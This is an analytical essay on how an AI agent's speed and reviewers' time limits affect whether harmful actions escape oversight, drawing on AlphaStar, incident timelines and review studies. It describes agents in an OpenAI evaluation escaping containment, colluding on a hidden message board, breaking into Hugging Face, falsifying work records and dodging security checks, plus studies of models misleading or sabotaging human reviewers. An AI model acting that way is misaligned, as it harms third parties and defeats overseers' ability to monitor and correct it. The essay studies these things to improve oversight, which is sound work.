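Researchers and game players have already argued about whether speed should count as skill. In the video game StarCraft II, opponents build economies and armies in real time, and a player who gives fast, precise commands can beat a larger army. In December 2018 AlphaStar, an AI agent built by DeepMind, beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the result, put the agent's average at about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that the agent had won through better decisions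 rather than faster clicking.

Five days later DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire hot-keys had inflated TLO's count, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who reported five-second bursts of more than 1,000 actions a minute.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reviewed AlphaStar's recorded games. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions a minute than MaNa (180 against 270) and had a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, and most of those actions contributed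 to the fight.

Korzekwa also examined 15 games between human professionals and found no player who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions. He concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to establish than many critics believed. He had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, and he says he is not an expert at the game.

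Korzekwa's analysis gives a reason to distrust average action rates in oversight too. An agent could keep a reasonable hourly average and still complete a harmful sequence in one burst. He noticed that AlphaStar seemed to save much of its limited action allowance for decisive moments. Commands are worth most in combat, so this pattern can arise without any thought about the opponent's attention, even though it resembles an agent timing its actions to avoid notice. The timing test therefore has to vary the reviewer's schedule and can't rely on a suspicious pattern alone.

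Before AlphaStar played the public online, the team restricted its reflexes to make the contest fairer, Scientific American reported. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the new limits. AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, and it had to move a camera around the map as people do. The team acknowledged that no notion of fairness is universally accepted for such matches, and chose the conditions in consultation with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's developer. TLO judged the result "very fair", though by then he was on the team and an author of the paper.

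Under these limits AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, so it had considerable skill besides speed. We can't tell from the ranking how much speed had contributed to the earlier wins, because DeepMind had also changed the camera, the training, the maps and the opponents. This is the same attribution problem as in the two-by-two example, but with fewer of the cells filled in.

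In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared agents that differed only in their action limit, using one map and a shorter training run. They rated the agents on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

| Action limit, relative to the one chosen for AlphaStar | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
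| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, and even at a tenth of it the agent rated far above the elite bot. Loosening the limit made the agent worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed to act faster spent their training refining control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

If that explanation is right, slowing an agent during a test and training it to work slowly are different experiments. An agent that has always worked faster than its reviewers may never have needed to learn concealment. If an evaluator slows it for a test, it may fail to evade review, and the evaluator may conclude that it lacks stealth. The same model trained at a slower pace might have learned to hide its actions. The StarCraft example doesn't establish that this would happen with reviewers, but it is a reason not to treat the slow row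 of the table as a limit on what the model could learn.

Some people thought the argument about fairness was a mistake from the start. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that critics can respond to each concession with another complaint. If the agent's click rate matches a person's, they can object to its perfect precision, and if it has to use a virtual mouse, they can object that human eyes can't see the whole screen at once.

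The regress is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether AlphaStar is the better strategist. It matters less to a company supervising an agent, because the company doesn't owe the agent a fair match. The company can slow the agent down simply to make harm less likely. It also has no reason to ignore an advantage the agent will have at work just because that advantage would be unfair in a game.

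### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) offers a more general way to separate speed from skill. It uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in particular circumstances. For example, a person who loses track of a long, complicated sentence still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

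Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance to compare different kinds of mind. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they drop toys because their hands are clumsy. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language from infancy. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which makes it more likely that he lacked the competence for it.

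Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair, all of which carry over to tests of stealth:

- **Limit machines like humans.** In one of Firestone's examples, researchers made image-recognition systems look at pictures through a model of the human eye. To make those systems mistake a cat for a dog, they had to change the picture so much that people who saw it briefly made the same mistake. The counterpart in a stealth test is to slow the agent.
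- **Limit humans like machines.** Image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, their answers agreed with the machine's strange ones more often than chance would predict. A stealth test could put its human participants in the agent's position by giving them scripts that issue commands at machine speed. If they then got past reviewers as often as the agent, speed would be a likely explanation for its lead.
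- **Align the task to each.** Sometimes a fair comparison needs different conditions for each side. If the same reviewer has to read everything that the employee and the agent in the earlier example do in an hour, each of the agent's actions gets one-seventh of the scrutiny. An aligned test would give both the same review time per action.

Firestone mentions calculation speed and superhuman response times as advantages that machines have over people in games. His distinction between performance and competence supports the skill view, since a speed advantage can raise an agent's performance without making it more competent at hiding. The distinction also explains how a short time limit on the agent can mislead evaluators, who may mistake poor performance for a lack of competence.

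But his question is whether machines process information as people do, and a difference in speed may be superficial for that purpose. Speed is harder to ignore for someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. If the agent will work fast and its reviewers will be hurried, the risk depends on how it performs under those conditions. Its competence helps to predict what will happen when the conditions change.

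### Thresholds and the gap between teams

Suppose a company refuses to deploy any model that gets harmful actions past review in more than 30% of attempts. In testing, it gives its reviewers plenty of time, measures a rate of 20% and deploys the fast agent. A year later, the workload has doubled, reviews have become short and the true rate is 60%. A rule that requires new tests only when the model changes would not require one here, because the model is the same.

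A threshold based on the skill view does no better. The model would score about 10% both before and after the change, so the company would be within its limit even though six in ten attempts succeeded. Stealth is worth measuring, but a threshold meant to control harm has to refer to deployment conditions.

Barrett and colleagues discuss the commercial pressure to weaken oversight and suggest that a developer could limit its safety case to environments with specified oversight mechanisms. They also ask developers to say in advance which changes would require a new evaluation, such as model updates and changes in deployment scope. A cut in review time per action should also require one.

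Having one team evaluate the model and another design the oversight creates another danger. Suppose the model team assumes that reviewers will have enough time, and finds that speed adds 10 points to the agent's success. The oversight team assumes that the agent will work at a human pace, and finds that short reviews add 15. Both results are correct, but together they account for only 25 of the 50 points. The other 25 come from the interaction between speed and short reviews, and neither team reports them.

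Each team has tested its own part, assuming the other is sound. The remedy is for someone to test the combination the company will actually use, here a fast agent and a short review, and to be responsible for the result. That person would see 60% and know there was a problem before anyone decided how to divide the blame.

The company can also choose a remedy without dividing the blame. Longer reviews alone would reduce success to 20%, and a slower agent alone would reduce it to 25%, so either would meet a limit of 30%. A limit of 15% would require both. Where either would be enough, the company can reasonably choose by comparing the cost of lost output with that of extra reviewers.

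### Who the law holds responsible

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between companies in a similar way. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider would therefore normally be responsible if a system had no stop button, and the deployer if a reviewer lacked training or authority.

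Machine speed fits this division badly. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which is close to the relational view, but the Act sets no minimum review time or ratio of reviewers to actions. In the two-by-two example, the provider and the deployer could each choose the order of changes that makes its own share smallest. The provider could say that speed adds only 10 points if the deployer gives its reviewers enough time, and the deployer could answer that its short reviews add only 15 points if the provider supplies an agent that works at a human pace.

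In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe a wider "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is spread across the companies that build and use an agent. The Act distinguishes between the model provider, the provider of the system built on the model, and the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen the existing gaps in what these companies know. With speed, for example, the model provider knows how quickly the model can produce output, the system provider decides how many copies can run at once, and the deployer knows how many people will review the work. None of them could fill in the table without information from the others. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

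These duties will not apply to many agents. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The EU has also delayed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to identify and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to do this.

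Google DeepMind's argument covers agents that write software inside the company that developed them, and such agents would often fall outside the high-risk categories. In that case, the provider and the deployer are the same company, so neither can pass the problem to the other through a contract. The company's own rules therefore largely determine whether anyone measures the fast agent together with the hurried reviewer.

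## What incidents show about speed and missing oversight

When an incident has a recorded timeline, we can estimate whether speed made the difference by lengthening the time the machine took, keeping people's reaction time the same, and checking whether the harm would still occur before people react. The result is only approximate because people may react differently to a slower machine.

### Two failures without scheming

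Knight Capital's faulty trading program ran for 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August 2012. The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed the controls it did have. The program sent four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the regulator's text in UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Staff knew something was wrong, but orders kept going out while they looked for the fault because the firm's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to order entry and could not stop them, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

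A slower program would have lost Knight less money. At a tenth of the pace, it would have sent about 400,000 orders in the same 45 minutes. But nobody would have noticed it any sooner, and the best chance to stop it came before it sent any orders. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* reports the SEC's finding that an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

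Speed explains more of the CrowdStrike outage. The security company released a faulty update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers were at risk until 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to a company statement quoted in Bizz Buzz's *CrowdStrike* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers went into reboot loops. That averages about 100,000 a minute. Recovery took much longer, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July.

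People notice when computers crash, even if no reviewer is checking. If CrowdStrike's update had spread at a tenth of the speed and the company had reacted just as quickly, about 800,000 computers would have crashed. The company could have got much the same protection by sending the update to a small group first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution and looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, some broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group METR carried out with Redwood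 Research.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an internal team sees an agent using an unsanctioned message board |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigate an outage, find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
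| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak from a Hugging Face production machine |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on one |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

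The agents took 11 hours and 29 minutes to get from the first leak to running commands. OpenAI began stopping runs 205 hours after that leak. The agents could have taken 17 times as long and still have begun running commands before OpenAI started stopping runs.

Hugging Face reacted faster, so it is less clear whether a slower attack would have been stopped there. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, in which the last recovered action came less than 58 hours after the first leak. Agents working at a seventh of the pace would have needed 80 hours to start running commands, so Hugging Face might have locked them out first. But Hugging Face (2026) says in *Security incident disclosure* that its detection system found the intrusion by correlating signals. A slower attack would have produced fewer signals a day, so it might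 have taken longer to detect.

Slower agents might also have run out of time for reasons unrelated to review. Many of the agents stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, so slower agents stopped at the same time would have been less likely to have joined it.

Events on 19 July provide the best evidence of a real speed advantage, because people were investigating this time and the agents still outpaced them. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI's timeline puts the theft of access tokens and the reading of 956 stored secrets at 14:43, almost three hours before responders began to stop the runs. If the alert had come at the same point and the responders had taken as long, agents working at half the pace would still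 have succeeded with 14 minutes to spare, but at a third of the pace they would have been too late.

Two weeks earlier, however, the agents' heavy traffic had knocked out the internal service, which led OpenAI to open its investigation on 5 July. With less traffic, the agents might have kept control of the service for longer.

### Nobody looking, or nobody keeping up?

A delay of days or weeks can come from a review backlog as well as from a lack of review. With the ten agents in the earlier example, an action taken after 30 hours of work would wait about six weeks for review. To tell which caused a delay, one has to know whether anyone was working through a queue.

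Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been watching these agents. The company had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but mainly for internal coding agents, not research workloads like these. Nor could people have reviewed every action by hand. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at the pace in the earlier example, 10,000 agents would need 35,000 reviewers.

People did investigate the security alerts, however. On 27 June responders traced the suspicious activity to the evaluation and discovered that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route to other systems. This was two weeks before the first leak at Hugging Face, but on-call staff advised against stopping the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had administrator-level control of the service, and two days later OpenAI resumed the evaluations with some weaknesses fixed. According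 to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Failing to act was an error of judgement, and slowing the agents would not obviously have corrected it.

Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes thousands of small decisions "executed at machine speed". The average rate was lower than that phrase suggests. The company recovered about 17,600 actions spanning nearly 108 hours, or 163 an hour, which is less than half the rate of the single agent in the worked example. Even if all of them had occurred in the 58 hours after the first leak, three people on duty at a time could have read them at 30 seconds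 each. But the reviewers would first have had to separate these actions from everything else in the logs, and any actions that Hugging Face did not recover would add to the total.

OpenAI claims the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, people would have had plenty of time to step in. But OpenAI is assessing its own monitoring in hindsight, and it gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. An alert also has to lead to a decision, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of software flagging a concern, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. An hour is short compared with the eleven and a half hours between the first leak and the first commands. But if the leak itself set off the alert, an hour would be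 too long, because agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes later.

Two other incidents involve longer gaps. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models that went back to April. Slowing the agent would hardly have helped in the Medicare case. If opening a file takes a minute, an agent a thousand times slower would finish within 17 hours, still weeks before OpenAI learned of it. But the dates alone do not show whether a reviewer was behind, had seen the activity and dismissed it, or did not exist. Anthropic may also have known about the breaches before it disclosed them.

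| Incident | First harmful action | Harm complete | Detection | Containment | Would a slower machine have been caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Market opening, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes later | During trading, after unheeded emails | After 45 minutes | No sooner, but with smaller losses |
| CrowdStrike | 04:09, 19 July 2024 | 05:27 | Within 78 minutes | 05:27 | Yes, after fewer crashes |
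| Hugging Face attack, stopped by Hugging Face | 04:38, 11 July 2026 | 13 July | By 13 July | 13 July | Possibly, before it ran commands |
| Hugging Face attack, stopped by OpenAI | 04:38, 11 July 2026 | 13 July | 19–20 July | From 19 July | No, even at a seventeenth of the pace |
| Attack on OpenAI's systems | Before 12:03, 19 July 2026 | Secrets read from 14:43 | 12:03 | From 17:37 | Yes, at a third of the pace |
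| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 18 June | August | – | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic's models | April 2026 | – | By 30 July | – | Dates alone cannot settle it |

### What the agents hid, and from whom

METR found a good deal of concealment in the ExploitGym runs, almost all of it aimed at software. The agents expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set the scorer to read those records. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records, and about 7% falsified some entries, in what appeared to be small tests. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks.

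Attempts to deceive people were rare and mostly weak. In one of the clearer cases, an agent wrote an innocent-looking description for a malicious code change at Hugging Face. No agent alerted a human to what was going on, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, and says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These may have been different logs, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy.

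On the skill view, the falsified records are some evidence of stealth. The lack of deception aimed at people is much weaker evidence about what the agents can do. Hardly anyone was reading their work, so they had little reason to hide it, and a developer could not use this incident to argue that they were unable to. METR's search may also have missed cases. It relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that these reviewers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

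### What the number of agents added

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. When one agent found working Hugging Face credentials, it posted them for the rest. After another agent confirmed the first leak, participation among agents active on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of OpenAI's internal service.

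METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody tested this by giving one agent the same total budget. The group also duplicated work, had conflicts and, in the period METR studied, never found a general way to fool the scorer. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

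The volume of activity makes it hard for a human reviewer to understand, but not necessarily hard to notice. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take one person over 14 weeks of full-time work. But METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of them concerned the attack, so a random sample of five would have had a 99% chance of including at least one that did. The messages were terse and often hard to follow out of context, so a reviewer might have needed a larger sample to realise what was happening.

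Working out the full story was much harder. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, but still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Many single transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its logs.

### Missing evidence about the reviewers

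OpenAI does not report how many people were handling alerts on 27 June, how many other alerts they had, or why they thought the run could continue. Without this information, we can't rule out that the number of alerts contributed to the poor decision. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

METR could not fill the gap, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's own investigation. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that, apart from the exceptions it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and called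 for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

The timing data are limited too. METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but none for individual actions, so METR estimated those and checked its estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates are good enough to put the main events in order, but they leave doubt about the timing of short bursts, when a speed advantage may matter most. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically. To help assess the role of speed, those logs would need to record when each action took effect, when a person first opened the alert, and how many other alerts were waiting.

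## Time limits on the human reviewer

During the attack on Hugging Face, the time people had to react depended on events, but in an experiment the evaluator sets the time limit. That limit affects the evasion rate, which is the share of faulty or harmful items that reviewers let through. The same model can look much more evasive when reviewers have three minutes than when they have thirty.

### A detection curve

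Let *D*(*t*) be the probability that a reviewer has caught a fault after *t* minutes. A simple curve for it is:

*D*(*t*) = *D*max(1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*))

*D*max is the probability that the reviewer would catch the fault with unlimited time. It is below 1 if the reviewer may lack the expertise to recognise the fault, or if the fault may be missing from the log. The time constant *τ* (tau) measures how slow the search is. After *τ* minutes, the probability of having caught the fault has reached 63% of *D*max. The evasion rate is 1 − *D*(*t*).

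If *D*max is 0.8 and *τ* is 10 minutes, for example, a fault escapes 79% of the time after 3 minutes of review, 49% after 10 and 24% after 30. These values are invented, but the shape of the curve has a basis in search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. It describes someone who searches at a steady rate and never gets a better idea of where to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same curve to checking AI drafts, but without a ceiling, so a reviewer with enough time always finds the fault.

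An agent could hide a fault in ways that change either parameter. Tangled code might double the time constant, and a flaw that only a specialist would recognise might halve the chance that an ordinary reviewer ever catches it.

| Share of faults that escape (invented) | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fault (*D*max 0.8, *τ* 10) | 79% | 49% | 24% | 20% |
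| Fault in tangled code (*D*max 0.8, *τ* 20) | 89% | 69% | 38% | 24% |
| Specialist fault (*D*max 0.4, *τ* 10) | 90% | 75% | 62% | 60% |

A study that gave reviewers three minutes would show little difference between tangled and specialist faults. With an hour, the reviewer catches most of the tangled faults but still misses most of the specialist ones. Comparing studies with different time limits can even rank models in the wrong order, because a plain fault escapes review more often at 3 minutes (79%) than a tangled one does at 10 (69%).

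Reviewers sometimes withhold approval even when they have found no fault, and sometimes do worse when they look for longer. The curve does not account for either possibility.

### Reviewers with three to ten minutes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's ratings and stands in for them. If people approve wrong answers that look right, the training may reward answers for looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge a model's output from before and after RLHF.

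Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes per item to judge answers about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. Each question came with two possible answers, and the model argued for one. Ten students had ten minutes per item to judge programs written for APPS, a set of coding problems, and could run their own tests. The models were small and are long out of date, so the experiment is now more useful for its method than as evidence about current systems.

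The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted as correct, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. Wen and colleagues give these rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but those figures are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% on both tasks. When they replaced the QuALITY reward model with one based on general chatbot preferences, the rise was similar, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

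The comparison model had already learned to imitate sample answers and programs, and lacked only the feedback stage. Reviewers did not know which version had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice. Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model could answer can't explain their rise. Laziness can't explain it either, because reviewers used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both versions and spent slightly longer on the feedback-trained model's APPS programs (558 seconds against 540).

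Wen and colleagues never varied the three-minute limit. The QuALITY passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take over 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In three minutes, a reviewer could read about a fifth of the passage and had to search for the relevant lines or trust the AI about the rest. The experiment shows that feedback training made wrong answers harder to catch in three minutes. With an hour, reviewers might have caught nearly all of them or still missed many.

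In the APPS results, wrong programs written after the training had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which makes them slower to read. They also tended to pass the three to five simple tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from before the training usually failed the first test. These results suggest that more time would help a reviewer follow the logic, but would help less with the tests if the reviewer spent it writing more of the same kind.

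One result doesn't fit the detection curve. After the language model was trained with the QuALITY reward model, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of its answers, counting both wrong answers they accepted and right ones they rejected, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A reviewer who spends three minutes reading a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may judge it less accurately than one who never reads the argument.

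*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since challenged the explanation for the rise. The three researchers went through the code and found that the QuALITY reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model in training was given a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could only learn to be persuasive. The original paper's first author told the researchers that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but that paper does not mention the choice to withhold text.

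Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, with the full passage restored, a newer base model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed flat in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

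Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback can in principle teach a model to mislead. The false-positive rates are still valid measurements of what hurried people accepted, but the claim that ordinary training produced the outputs that fooled them is now weaker. On APPS, for example, the training limited programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues think may have encouraged dense code. If so, a setting unrelated to deception made programs slower to check, and under a ten-minute limit this would have raised the evasion rate.

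### Too much to read

The amount of material can put a reviewer under as much pressure as a time limit. Benton and colleagues relied on this in the human decision sabotage test in Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024). Participants made fictional business decisions based on more information than they could absorb without an AI model's help. The experimenters instructed the model to steer them to the wrong decision without looking suspicious. Some versions of the model pushed participants harder than others, and a control version didn't push them at all. Afterwards participants rated how suspicious the model's behaviour had seemed.

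Participants who worked with the most aggressive version of the model made the correct decision less often, but they were also more suspicious of it. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the sabotage, some while checking the model's work. Others seemed to accept its advice without question, and Anthropic concluded that apathy or excessive trust could explain the wrong decisions as well as skilled manipulation could. Anthropic's summary describes these results without stating a time limit, the number of participants or any rates.

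The control version shows how often people get the decision wrong even with honest help, which removes one alternative explanation for the wrong decisions, but excessive trust remains another. Participants who accept any advice, like the hurried users in the earlier invented example, will be right with an honest model and wrong with a saboteur, so the gap between the two versions may have nothing to do with concealment. Giving participants less time or more to read would probably widen the gap.

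Google DeepMind's Decision Sabotage task tests the same kind of influence as Anthropic's 2024 experiment, and newer models often succeeded at it undetected. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case judged the task weak evidence about stealth. Models have probably become better at subtle influence since 2024, but comparing the two results doesn't show by how much, because the experiments may also have differed in how much people had to read and how long they had to read it.

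Anthropic also tested whether one model could get bugs past another model's review. The attacker succeeded about 10% of the time when Claude 3 Opus was the reviewer and about 1% of the time when the reviewer was the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A study's choice of reviewers can therefore matter as much as how much time it gives them.

### Time allowed and time used

Several experiments from 2026 help show whether more time improves review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent at their own pace. Two of each person's six tasks contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. In the 71 silent-defect cases with a usable outcome, participants made additional checks in 65 but resolved the defect in 28.

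| How the review of a silent defect ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with cancelled charges would not. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer who doesn't think of that test could check for an hour and still miss the fault.

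Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Nobody assigned these times, so the difference doesn't necessarily support the detection curve. A participant who found a defect then had to repair it and test the repair, so finding it may have caused some of the extra time. Difficulty and skill also mattered. Participants resolved the defect 8% of the time on one task and 75% on another, and advanced programmers resolved 57% of defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

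In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A longer time limit doesn't help a reviewer who stops early because they are satisfied with the work. On the illustrative curve, a reviewer who stops after 6 minutes of a 30-minute allowance lets 64% of plain faults through, compared with 24% for one who uses the full 30 minutes.

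Reviewers can also improve without checking more often. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done. In the second round, participants resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but made additional checks at the same rate as before. The clearest gain was in recognising defects, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

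The link between time and accuracy is even weaker when people review a web-browsing agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such an agent's trace, the record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. Ten of the twelve completed attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices were wrong. In six attempts, the agent estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

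The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. A checklist of requirements and assumptions gave the highest accuracy, 77%, and took the longest, at 525 seconds on average. A flowchart gave 57% in 391 seconds. When the answer was wrong, people with a written summary caught the error more often than people with the flowchart (52% against 39%) and took less time (294 seconds against 427). The slower group was therefore not always the more accurate one, though each display came with its own tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these results.

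For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set a soft deadline of five minutes and compared the agent's existing display with a redesigned one built around the checklist. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right ones. Participants spent about as long on errors they missed as on errors they caught (252 and 271 seconds with the old display, 234 and 230 with the new). When they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake with the new display.

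A better tool can still help reviewers do more in the same time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. Those with an AI assistant were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. On the curve, a tool that halves *τ* makes ten minutes of review as effective as twenty, and the evasion rate for a plain fault falls from 49% to 31%. Two studies with the same time limit can therefore report different evasion rates because one gave its reviewers better tools.

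None of these studies randomly assigned people different amounts of time. Lijo varied the amount of effort, but the reviewers were AI models. In each session, Lijo asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check nine financial figures in a short brief by looking up lines in company accounts. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs and, in one experiment, set the number of lookups. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which covered every line.

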